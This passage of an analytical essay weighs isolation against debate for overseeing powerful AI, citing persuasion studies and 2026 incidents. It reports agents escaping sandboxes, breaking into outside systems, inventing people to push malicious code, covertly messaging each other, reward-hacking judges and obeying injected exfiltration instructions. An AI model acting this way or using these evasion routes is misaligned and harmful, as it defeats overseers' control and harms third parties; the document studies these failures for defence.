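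Under the rules, the gatekeeper also lacks most of the protections a hospital would use. One person has sole power over the release, can't consult friends and can't walk away. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player may announce that it has supplied one. On the other hand, a real system could have months instead of two hours, and might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. He suggested that others try the game with a committee of gatekeepers, and he calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They still count against the claim that a person who has firmly resolved to say no can't be talked out of it, since that takes only one counterexample.

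### How far a conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later measured persuasion by AI systems on a much larger scale, in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation took about 14 minutes. The table compares the shifts in rating with those of a control group who chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

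| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

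In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Isolation that limits a system's output can therefore reduce persuasion, but cutting the words by four-fifths removed only about 30% of the effect. The hospital would still have a system as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

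Participants also could not tell when someone was misleading them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. An operator's feeling of being well informed after reading a proposal is therefore little evidence that the proposal is accurate.

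Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the shift caused by AI had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading doesn't protect a score that the operator enters immediately, but it suggests that the hospital should not let the same operator decide that afternoon whether to begin a trial.

### When the reader has not asked to be persuaded

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report a much less alarming figure in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and the other features of commercial products, and 3,160 American voters used it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants received a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. Other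 participants used the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote about a payment of $1,500 a month, that would mean a shift of 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and 21 points from the open conversation.

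The hidden version had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to it had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.057 standard deviations per person, still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

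Unlike these users, an operator in a sealed room is there to discuss the system's proposal. The system's goal is a high score for that proposal, so it can try to persuade the operator from the start. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to this case. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The researchers fixed the topic in advance and did not announce the slant, much as if the hospital asked a system about a drug that the system had some reason to favour.

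The eight-week result is more reassuring about matters unrelated to the task. A system trying to change the operator's politics while discussing tumours would have few natural chances to bring up politics, and forcing the subject might make the operator suspicious.

### Whether an opponent helps the judge

In early experiments on debate, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about a science-fiction story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system defends an assigned answer. Debate helped judges answer more accurately, and human judges did better than language models. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried tasks on which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate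 did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting a text that the judge couldn't look up.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), tests whether debate can correct a belief the judge already holds. They recruited 507 people across five conditions and asked them about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their subject. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

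| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate and voted as a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate and voted, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Having an opponent clearly improved accuracy, but people who read a debate were still wrong in about two cases out of five, compared with half if they had guessed. Confident verdicts were somewhat more reliable. When people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% of their verdicts were right, but only 28% of all verdicts were that confident. Letting people discuss the debate with each other before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

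Language models were less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. On panels of copies of one model, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed on panels of different models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew many of the answers already.

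*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at what a model does when it judges. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model read both and ruled on the solution. The researchers compared this with a version in which the solver defended its answer without a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which is out of 100 and gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong solutions. They also reviewed a set of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

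| Debaters and judge | Change in score with a critic | Verdicts the judge checked, without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

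The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. The main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic, summarising the disagreement as if reporting testimony.

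Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the failure is easy to imagine in a hospital. An operator who used to work through each proposal might start to assume that the critic would have flagged any error. The hospital could test for this by inserting proposals with known errors and comparing the critic's record with that of an operator working alone.

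### Training debaters against a judge

The debaters in all these experiments had finished training. A debater that trains against one judge over many rounds has time to learn that judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. The researchers had the right answers but did not give them to the judge, so they could see when its judgments were wrong.

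Without a critic, the judge soon became unreliable. The solver's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, and the judge's evaluations became shorter and more superficial. When a critic trained alongside the solver, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra percentage points, because a hospital without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

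This worked only after the researchers had restricted the critic. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting each objection to 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic too little room to explain some subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues write that with debate training, "hacking the judge is probably the default result" unless developers restrict the players.

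An opposing debater can also manipulate the judge, but restricting what debaters could send the judge helped make the opponent useful. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people, too, were swayed by the number of claims. Both results favour combining isolation with debate by having debaters address the judge in short statements.

When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic learned to bluff and invent quotations, and the judge often believed the critic. Letting the solver reply kept the judge reliable for longer. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they tested finished models on single verdicts, while Kenton and colleagues measured the effect of replies over a whole training run.

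The researchers also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, although other tests showed that it could learn to recognise wrong answers accurately. Part of the problem is therefore the judge, who may not believe an honest critic.

### The accusation problem

A debate needs the judge to keep reading both sides, which is unwise if one of them is manipulating the judge. Wei Dai raised this difficulty in the 2019 discussion of BoMAI. Suppose Alice is about to lose and tells the judge that Bob's messages are manipulative and that anyone who reads more of them will fall under his control. If she is right, the judge can't safely let Bob reply, but if she is lying, refusing him a reply silences an honest debater. Asking Alice for an explanation doesn't help much, since the explanation could itself be manipulative.

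Cohen first appealed to debate's assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, then suggested a rule. If Alice tells the judge to stop reading Bob, the judge does so and flips coins to give Alice a 25% chance of winning. A debater with an even chance of winning would therefore halve that chance by making a false accusation.

Dai pointed out that the rule rewards a debater who really is manipulating the judge. If Bob is manipulating the judge and Alice catches him, Alice wins 25% of the time and Bob wins 75%. He would win only half the time by arguing honestly against an equal opponent, so he does better by manipulating the judge even if Alice always catches him. Dai expected the debaters to race to manipulate the judge first.

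Changing the percentage doesn't solve the problem. The table assumes two debaters who would each win half the time by honest argument.

| Accuser's chance of victory | Result for a debater who accuses falsely | Result for a manipulator who is caught |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Falls from 50% to 25% | Rises from 50% to 75% |
| 50% | Stays at 50% | Stays at 50% |
| 75% | Rises from 50% to 75% | Falls from 50% to 25% |

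The same conflict arises when the debaters are unequal. Let $h$ be Bob's chance of winning honestly, so that Alice's is $1-h$, and let $q$ be the chance of winning that the rule gives Alice if she accuses him. The judge can't tell a true accusation from a false one, so $q$ must be the same for both. Alice has no reason to accuse falsely if $q < 1-h$. Bob has no reason to attempt a manipulation that Alice will catch if his chance of winning after her accusation, $1-q$, is less than $h$, which means $q > 1-h$. No value of $q$ satisfies both conditions.

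The hospital could avoid this by using a game that isn't zero-sum. If an accusation gave each debater a 25% chance of winning and left a 50% chance that nobody won, evenly matched debaters would hurt their chances by accusing falsely or by getting caught manipulating the judge. But a debater with less than a 25% chance of winning would still gain from a false accusation. A debater who noticed real manipulation but expected to win 40% of the time would keep quiet, and the judge would go on reading the manipulative text.

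Cohen clarified that he would generally prefer to make Alice rebut Bob's statements in words, and punish Bob if she convinced the judge. Dai replied that this assumes human judges lack a large class of weaknesses. Some computer programs have flaws that a single harmful message can trigger, and if human judges have anything comparable, Alice's rebuttal would come too late. Dai found no argument in the original debate proposal that people lack such weaknesses, and Cohen had little to add.

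Cohen's rule does protect the judge in one way, because it stops the reading at once. But the verdict is then decided by chance, so the hospital would have to throw away the answer and any reward based on it. It could probably accept that loss if accusations were rare.

### An observer who can only end the session

Cohen also suggested dividing BoMAI's room in half. One operator converses with the system, while a second watches the first for signs of hypnosis or an attempt to communicate, and can only end the episode. The second operator never sees the screen, so the system can influence that person only through the first operator's behaviour. BoMAI would also lose its remaining reward if the second operator ended the episode, which gives it an incentive to avoid influence that the second operator could notice.

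Dai worried about influence that doesn't show. He thought the system might talk the operator into a view of the world that implied giving it full marks, or supply a series of answers that felt extremely insightful. He put the chance above 90% that hypnosis or something like this would be the system's best strategy if the episodes and answers were long enough. An observer would see an operator reading with interest. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments rated the AI's arguments highly and felt they had learned a lot, but people react the same way when they have been taught something true.

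Dai also worried that an operator might leave the room with a bad but very persuasive idea and spread it, even though the system would gain nothing from that. Cohen answered that the system would have no reason to make the idea spread or to help the operator gain power, and that results as surprising as human extinction rarely happen unless something is aiming for them. He proposed improving the room whenever an operator came out manipulated, then trying again.

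Dai thought that repeated attempts would add to the risk. Suppose one in 20 forms of manipulation would do irreversible harm, and each failure is an independent draw. A hospital that gave up after the first failure would face a 5% chance of such harm, but one that repaired the room after each failure and stopped after the tenth would face a 40% chance. Cohen doubted that the harmful forms were nearly that common, and neither had data.

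Several readers working separately might be a better safeguard than one observer. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, voting gave the best results. The hospital could have five people read the same debate in different rooms and vote before talking to one another. This helps against weaknesses that differ from person to person, but a message that exploits a weakness all five share would still win every vote.

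### Threats that no experiment has tested

The AI systems in these persuasion experiments were following instructions to persuade, not pursuing goals of their own, and none was far beyond human ability in general. Hackenburg and colleagues' results show that current systems can persuade people better than experts can in conversation, but a gap of a few points on a 100-point scale gives little basis for predicting what a much more capable system could do.

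The participants also changed their minds on questions where they were free to do so, whereas an operator with a strict rule, such as never carrying a document out of the room, has committed to following it. Only the role-plays tested that kind of commitment, and they involved very few people. An operator might also work with the same system every day for months, but Velez and colleagues' participants encountered hidden arguments only two or three times on average in eight weeks.

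The debate experiments leave a similar gap. Carro and colleagues' debaters defended statements the researchers assigned, rather than searching for the false claim people would most easily believe. Kenton and colleagues' debaters did adapt to their judge, but that judge was a language model. None of the experiments included a debater that was trained extensively against human judges and tried to get them to act outside the debate. None tested how judges respond when one debater accuses the other of manipulating them.

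Researchers could safely study part of this by training several hundred people to keep a harmless rule, paying them well for keeping it, and instructing an AI system to talk them out of it. Some participants would face the system alone, and others would also hear from a critic or have an observer watching. Publishing how often each group gave in would quantify the claim that Yudkowsky's games could only illustrate, though the result would cover just the systems available at the time.

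## Whether isolation holds, and what it costs

Training operators to resist persuasion achieves little if the barrier around the system fails or is too burdensome for anyone to use. Some researchers argue that no barrier can work, even in principle.

### The incomputability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that total containment is impossible because of limits on what any computer can work out. Their argument rests on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which will happen for every program and input. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes stops only if such a number exists. A procedure that could always predict halting would settle whether one exists without any number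 theory.

Suppose the hospital had a perfect safety checker, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, which always said correctly whether running program $R$ on input $D$ would hurt anyone. Someone could then write a program called HaltHarm. It runs any chosen program $T$ on an input $I$ and, if $T$ ever finishes, makes an infusion pump give a patient a dangerous dose. HaltHarm does harm exactly when $T$ finishes, so

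$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, no perfect checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system could run any program, so a checker would have to work for every program. They call a system containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and otherwise lets it act. They conclude that no single algorithm can do this in every case.

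This definition requires more than a barrier has to provide. The hospital could make HaltHarm harmless by unplugging the pump, without learning whether $T$ finishes. The proof depends on a similar fact, since it treats running $T$ as safe because a Turing machine, an idealised computer, is isolated from the outside world. Unplugging the pump fails to meet the definition only because it also stops harmless programs from using the pump. Alfonseca and colleagues know that developers could isolate a system completely, but set this option aside because developers would lose the benefits of superintelligent AI.

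The theorem is therefore about deciding what to let out. It applies to anyone who must decide whether to approve whatever program a system hands over, including a judge in a debate. Even with optimal play, debate could not solve the halting problem, which lies outside PSPACE, so the theorem gives the hospital no reason to prefer debate to isolation.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that developers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs.

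That suggestion now looks likely to make AI agents much less useful, because much of their value comes from writing and running their own programs. A time limit would sacrifice less of that value. Running a program for a million steps on an isolated machine always shows whether it finishes within that limit.

A checker can also avoid approving any harmful program by approving only those it can prove harmless, though it will then reject many good ones. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly say that any practical method must accept some rate of error, but every error could be a rejection of a good program. They doubt that such restricted checks would be useful for problems like epidemics and climate change. The objection is fair, and it applies to the hospital too, because nobody has a formal definition of harm to check a cancer proposal against.

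### Pessimism without the theorem

Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs, but reaches a similar conclusion from earlier work on boxing. It describes powerful AI systems as uncontainable and quotes the claim that most researchers think nobody can maintain confinement. In 2012, Yampolskiy wrote that people should never let an AI system out of its box. On these views, the hospital must keep its barrier up indefinitely and should expect it to fail eventually.

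The survey reports only opinion, but simple arithmetic supports part of this. If a barrier has a 0.1% chance of failing in any month, the chance of at least one failure over ten years is 11%. If the monthly chance is 1%, it is 70%. Both figures assume that the risk stays level, though it would probably rise as the hospital installed more capable systems. Isolation looks much better for short tests, since even the weaker barrier has only about a 0.2% chance of failing in a given week.

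### Three kinds of failure in 2026

In 2026 AI agents did unauthorised things on the real internet several times, so people no longer had to rely on imagined systems. Press accounts often group these incidents together. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counts three major cases of agents evading their sandboxes, but one of them is a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which, AISI says, no model escaped. The hospital can learn different things about isolation from an incident depending on whether the agents broke a barrier, somebody failed to put one up, or the testers deliberately left the way open.

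OpenAI's barriers broke, most seriously in the Hugging Face incident. In September, OpenAI paused some training of its latest internal model after an agent reached a chatbot outside its environment, according to *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* by the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green (2026). In August, the security company Trail of Bits found that a standard virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one, failed to contain a cyber-capable OpenAI model, as Schneier (2026) reported in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

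After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to be doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment online.

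The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* counts six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A developer that runs so many tests has to allow for events that rare. Green remarks that a vendor's environment with direct internet access is not technically a sandbox defeat but is "kind of worse than one". A sandbox defeat at least shows that someone had tried to build a barrier. The hospital would face the same risk if it rented an isolated computer from a contractor and nobody checked the cable.

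AISI, by contrast, had deliberately switched on internet access. It wanted to measure the most models could do, so it also turned off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security challenge in July, across seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem and found no evidence of real-world harm.

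AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox protecting its own systems. This is weak evidence that the sandbox is strong, because nothing tested it. It is also weak evidence that the agents were restrained, because they already had a route to the internet and so had less reason to look for another. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, which fits the earlier argument that a system with no honest way to earn reward has little to lose. But AISI also saw agents break the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

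The remedies differ accordingly. OpenAI needed a stronger barrier and a quicker response when the barrier failed. Anthropic needed someone to confirm that its barrier was in place. AISI now requires its testers to justify giving an agent internet access, instead of granting it by default, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. It also wants containment that would still work if a model tested its limits.

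### Agents that share a component

A sandbox can work as designed and still fail to isolate an agent from other agents, because it controls what passes between one agent and the machine it runs on. If two sandboxed agents can write to and read from the same place, they can communicate through it without either one breaking the rules of its own sandbox. Green describes how OpenAI's agents, each in its own sandbox, could leave instructions for one another in a store of software shared by all the sandboxes, and how those instructions changed what the recipients did.

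Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy listed this kind of separation among their requirements in 2016. It is hard to achieve because the number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of agents. The roughly 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident form 719,400 pairs, and a single shared component can link them all. That component may belong to someone other than the developer. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

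Sharing also makes each weakness more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a flaw in its sandbox. There is about a 70% chance that at least one will. If the agents really are separate, an average of 1.2 of them will be able to use such a flaw. If they can leave each other messages, one agent's discovery can let all 1,200 use it.

A hidden channel would be especially damaging to debate, which depends on the debaters being rivals. If the hospital ran Alice and Bob in separate sandboxes that shared a store of software, they might use it to agree on a plan that the judge never saw. The hospital could remove the store but not the transcript, because each debater has to read what the other writes.

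Green's other observation therefore matters here too. OpenAI found that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents". One had decided that attacking Hugging Face was clearly unethical, then reversed itself when another agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. A debater this easily led might concede because its opponent told it to. Training debaters against each other should reduce the problem, since a debater that obeys its opponent will usually lose. It would help less with instructions that don't affect the debater's chance of winning, such as a request to add a paragraph to the final proposal.

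Green thinks the same weakness could matter more outside the laboratory. Personal agents that read email and shared documents could pass harmful instructions to each other without any agent leaving its sandbox. Limiting what each agent can access would help only if the limit covered what the agents send each other.

### What the incidents leave untested

Green partly agrees with the security specialists who say that AI companies have simply not done containment properly. An OpenAI team saw an agent posting messages to others in late May, but the company did not act until early July. OpenAI's review, published in August, said the company was only then writing clearer rules on who could stop a run. Green concludes that nobody can yet tell how much of the fault lies with the models and how much with bad infrastructure.

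The evidence on software barriers is mixed, even when people build them with care. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), published in May, reports that widely used components held up in the company's products and that the parts that failed were ones the company had written itself. It therefore recommends mature tools. Three months later, Trail of Bits found a mature kind of tool inadequate. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different software and different attackers, but "mature" clearly covers a wide range of tools. According to a passage quoted by one of Schneier's readers, the model in the Trail of Bits test could not get out of a virtual machine built specifically for security, though the tester thought it might have escaped with more time.

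None of these incidents tested an air gap, which would have removed the network connection that each group of agents used. OpenAI's agents had a permitted connection, Anthropic's partner had left one in place and AISI had provided one. The incidents are strong evidence against assuming that a software sandbox will hold a capable agent. They give little reason to doubt physical separation, but they don't show that it works, and hardware designs like the one from Mickens and colleagues have not been tested against agents like these.

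Physical separation has its own weak points, including side channels, which leak information through unintended signals such as radio emissions. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that component costs do not prevent developers from limiting these leaks to around kilobits per second per server rack.

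Whether that limit is tight enough depends on what the hospital wants to keep in. At a leak rate of 1,000 bits per second, someone outside who received the signal perfectly would need about 127 years to copy a model with 500 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each. But the same leak could carry 28,800 pages of English a day, at 3,000 bits a page. The limit therefore protects well against the theft of a large model but poorly against messages, provided that someone is there to receive them.

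### Why developers grant access anyway

If an air gap would have prevented all these incidents, developers must have had reasons for not using one. In its account from May, Anthropic says that giving Claude more access has made its developers more productive. A year earlier, the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that level of access is now routine.

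Anthropic divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as the models gain abilities and access. Not using the models also means giving up more and more, because they can do work that used to require a person or a team.

Invented figures show how this leads a company to accept more risk. Suppose an agent with little access has a 1% chance a year of causing a failure that costs £100,000, so the expected loss is £1,000. Better training then cuts the chance to 0.1%, but wider access raises the cost of a failure to £10 million, so the expected loss rises to £10,000. If the value of the agent's work also rises from £50,000 to £500,000 a year, the company still gains far more than it expects to lose by granting the access.

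The calculation changes if the company doesn't bear the whole loss, because a developer that counts only its own losses will grant more access than one that also counts other people's. In July, the organisations whose systems Claude entered had no part in Anthropic's tests, and the maintainer who turned away the malicious code did not work for AISI. The calculation also works badly for a failure that nobody could recover from, because no gain in productivity would offset it. Anthropic does set limits based on how severe the damage could be. In April 2026 it judged the possible damage from Claude Mythos Preview too great for a general release.

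For other models, Anthropic aims to cap the damage by restricting what each product can reach. The table shows three of its designs as it described them in May.

| Product | Barrier | What the barrier costs | What a failure could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Claude can't reach the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions | The container |
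| Claude Code, for programmers | A sandbox on the user's computer | The user must understand the commands Claude asks permission to run | The user's working folder |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine that sees only folders the user selects | A whole virtual machine has to start first | The selected folders |

Isolation also caused problems that Anthropic did not expect. At first it ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and kept the machine only for code that the agent runs. Business customers complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, because the isolation that contained Claude also blocked the software. In another case, files could leave through a connection that Cowork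 needs, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic now treats approving a destination as permitting everything an agent could do there.

Green makes the same point with a prison that has impenetrable walls but a front gate that is open all day to visitors and parcels. The walls are still useful because they force everything through the gate, but security then depends on inspecting what passes. AI agents produce far too much for people to read, so other models have to inspect it, and people have to trust those models. Green calls this another version of the alignment problem, and it is close to the problem that debate tries to solve.

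Anthropic's experience suggests that a barrier is worth having even when the model does exactly what it is told. In an exercise in February, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that would send confidential login details out of the company. Claude carried them out in 24 of 25 attempts. Keeping the login details out of Claude's reach would have helped, but removing a motive to seek power would not have, because the harmful aim came from a person.

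### The cost of judging

Interaction-based schemes are less work to build but take more of people's time. The closest large-scale evidence comes from Claude Code, which originally asked users to approve each risky step. Users approved about 93% of requests, so they spent most of their effort on steps they were going to allow. Anthropic says users paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, since careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

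Putting Claude Code in a sandbox saved human time. The agent could work freely inside the sandbox, so it made 84% fewer permission requests. Anthropic also uses a second model for many approvals. This model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions it should stop. A hospital could use such a model to reduce an operator's workload, but not as its only protection.

Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, reports a similar conflict at Microsoft. Human review made an agent safer but less able to work alone, while permanent access rights had the opposite effect. Microsoft compromised by putting the controls in the software around the model.

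Debate also takes human attention, but the judge reads a short exchange instead of approving every step. Suppose each debate is 600 words, like those in Carro and colleagues' experiment, and a judge needs five minutes to read and decide. If people judged all 100,000 training debates, they would need about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work for one person. If a trained reward predictor scored all but one in 50, people would need about 167 hours. A hospital could easily spare that time, but the debaters would then learn mostly from what the predictor scores as a good argument.

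Checking one very important answer can take more judging time than this. At five minutes each, the 4,700 debates in the earlier example of sensitive debate would take almost 400 hours to judge.

Debate also takes extra computation. If the system's answer is 600 words and the debate about it adds another 600, the AI systems write twice as much, not counting any private reasoning or the work of an automated judge. Training a critic alongside the main system takes more computation still. This expense falls as computing gets cheaper, unlike the expense of five minutes of an oncologist's attention.

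| Arrangement | Cost before the first answer | Cost of each answer | Work it rules out or hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap with 1,000 approved answers | A separate computer, and 17 hours to check the list | Very little | Anything that needs free text or live data |
| BoMAI | A sealed room | An operator's time for the episode | Tasks that nobody can score without outside evidence |
| Open debate | Training the debaters and collecting human verdicts | A judge's time and extra computation | Proposals too fragile or too long to defend |
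| Boxed debate | The room and the training | A judge's time in the room and extra computation | The work that either BoMAI or open debate rules out |

Most of the cost of a room comes at the start, so it matters less as the hospital asks more questions, whereas judging costs about the same for every question. But the biggest drawback of isolation is usually the work that the system can no longer do.

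Keeping an isolated environment secure also takes continuous effort if people keep changing it. Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team who describes thousands of researchers building and altering training environments, where any change can undermine the assumptions that security depends on. A hospital with one sealed room and one kind of task would find this much easier than a company with thousands of environments.

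Isolation can make tests less informative as well. Green notes that evaluations work best when an agent doesn't know it is in one, and a sealed environment makes the evaluation obvious. AISI would also have learned less from an isolated test about what its agents could do, and so about the danger isolation is meant to guard against.

### A safety-case rating from 2024

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) rated arguments, including isolation, that a developer could use to show that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. They gave isolation top marks for practicality, meaning that a leading company could implement it within a year without fundamental research, and for maximum strength, meaning that it could reduce the risk to an acceptable level on its own.

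They rated its scalability as weak, although one heading in their appendix says "moderate". Their explanation fits the weak rating. A moderate rating requires the argument to apply to AI systems that automate at least half of all cognitive tasks, by economic value, in a large economy. They wrote that isolated systems could not do this because most such tasks involve interacting with the world. The weak rating therefore reflects limits on how useful an isolated system can be, not doubts about whether isolation would contain a more capable one.

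Two years later, the mark for practicality looks right for the research but too high for what companies do. The techniques existed, but some of the best-resourced AI developers still ran tests in environments that were broken or mistakenly connected to the internet, so being able to isolate a system within a year doesn't mean a company will do it.

The rating for strength has not been fairly tested. Clymer and colleagues meant a system with only a few intended channels that could not cause a catastrophe through any of them, such as one behind an air gap that interacts only with a few trusted developers. None of the systems in the 2026 incidents was isolated like this. They also warned that control measures might stop being convincing for systems much better than people at finding ways around them, because human testers would miss some weaknesses. The Trail of Bits result makes that worry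 more immediate for ordinary software barriers.

The low mark for scalability has held up best. Developers gave their agents more access as the agents became more useful, much as the rating implied. Some valuable work is an exception because it needs little from outside. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, that its Mythos model had found. Green noted that the attack extended well-known mathematical tools, and that its code ran in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. For work like this, people could load the published papers onto an isolated computer and check the result by running the code. The hospital could load its papers too, but it would have to open the door and run a trial to find out whether a new cancer treatment works.
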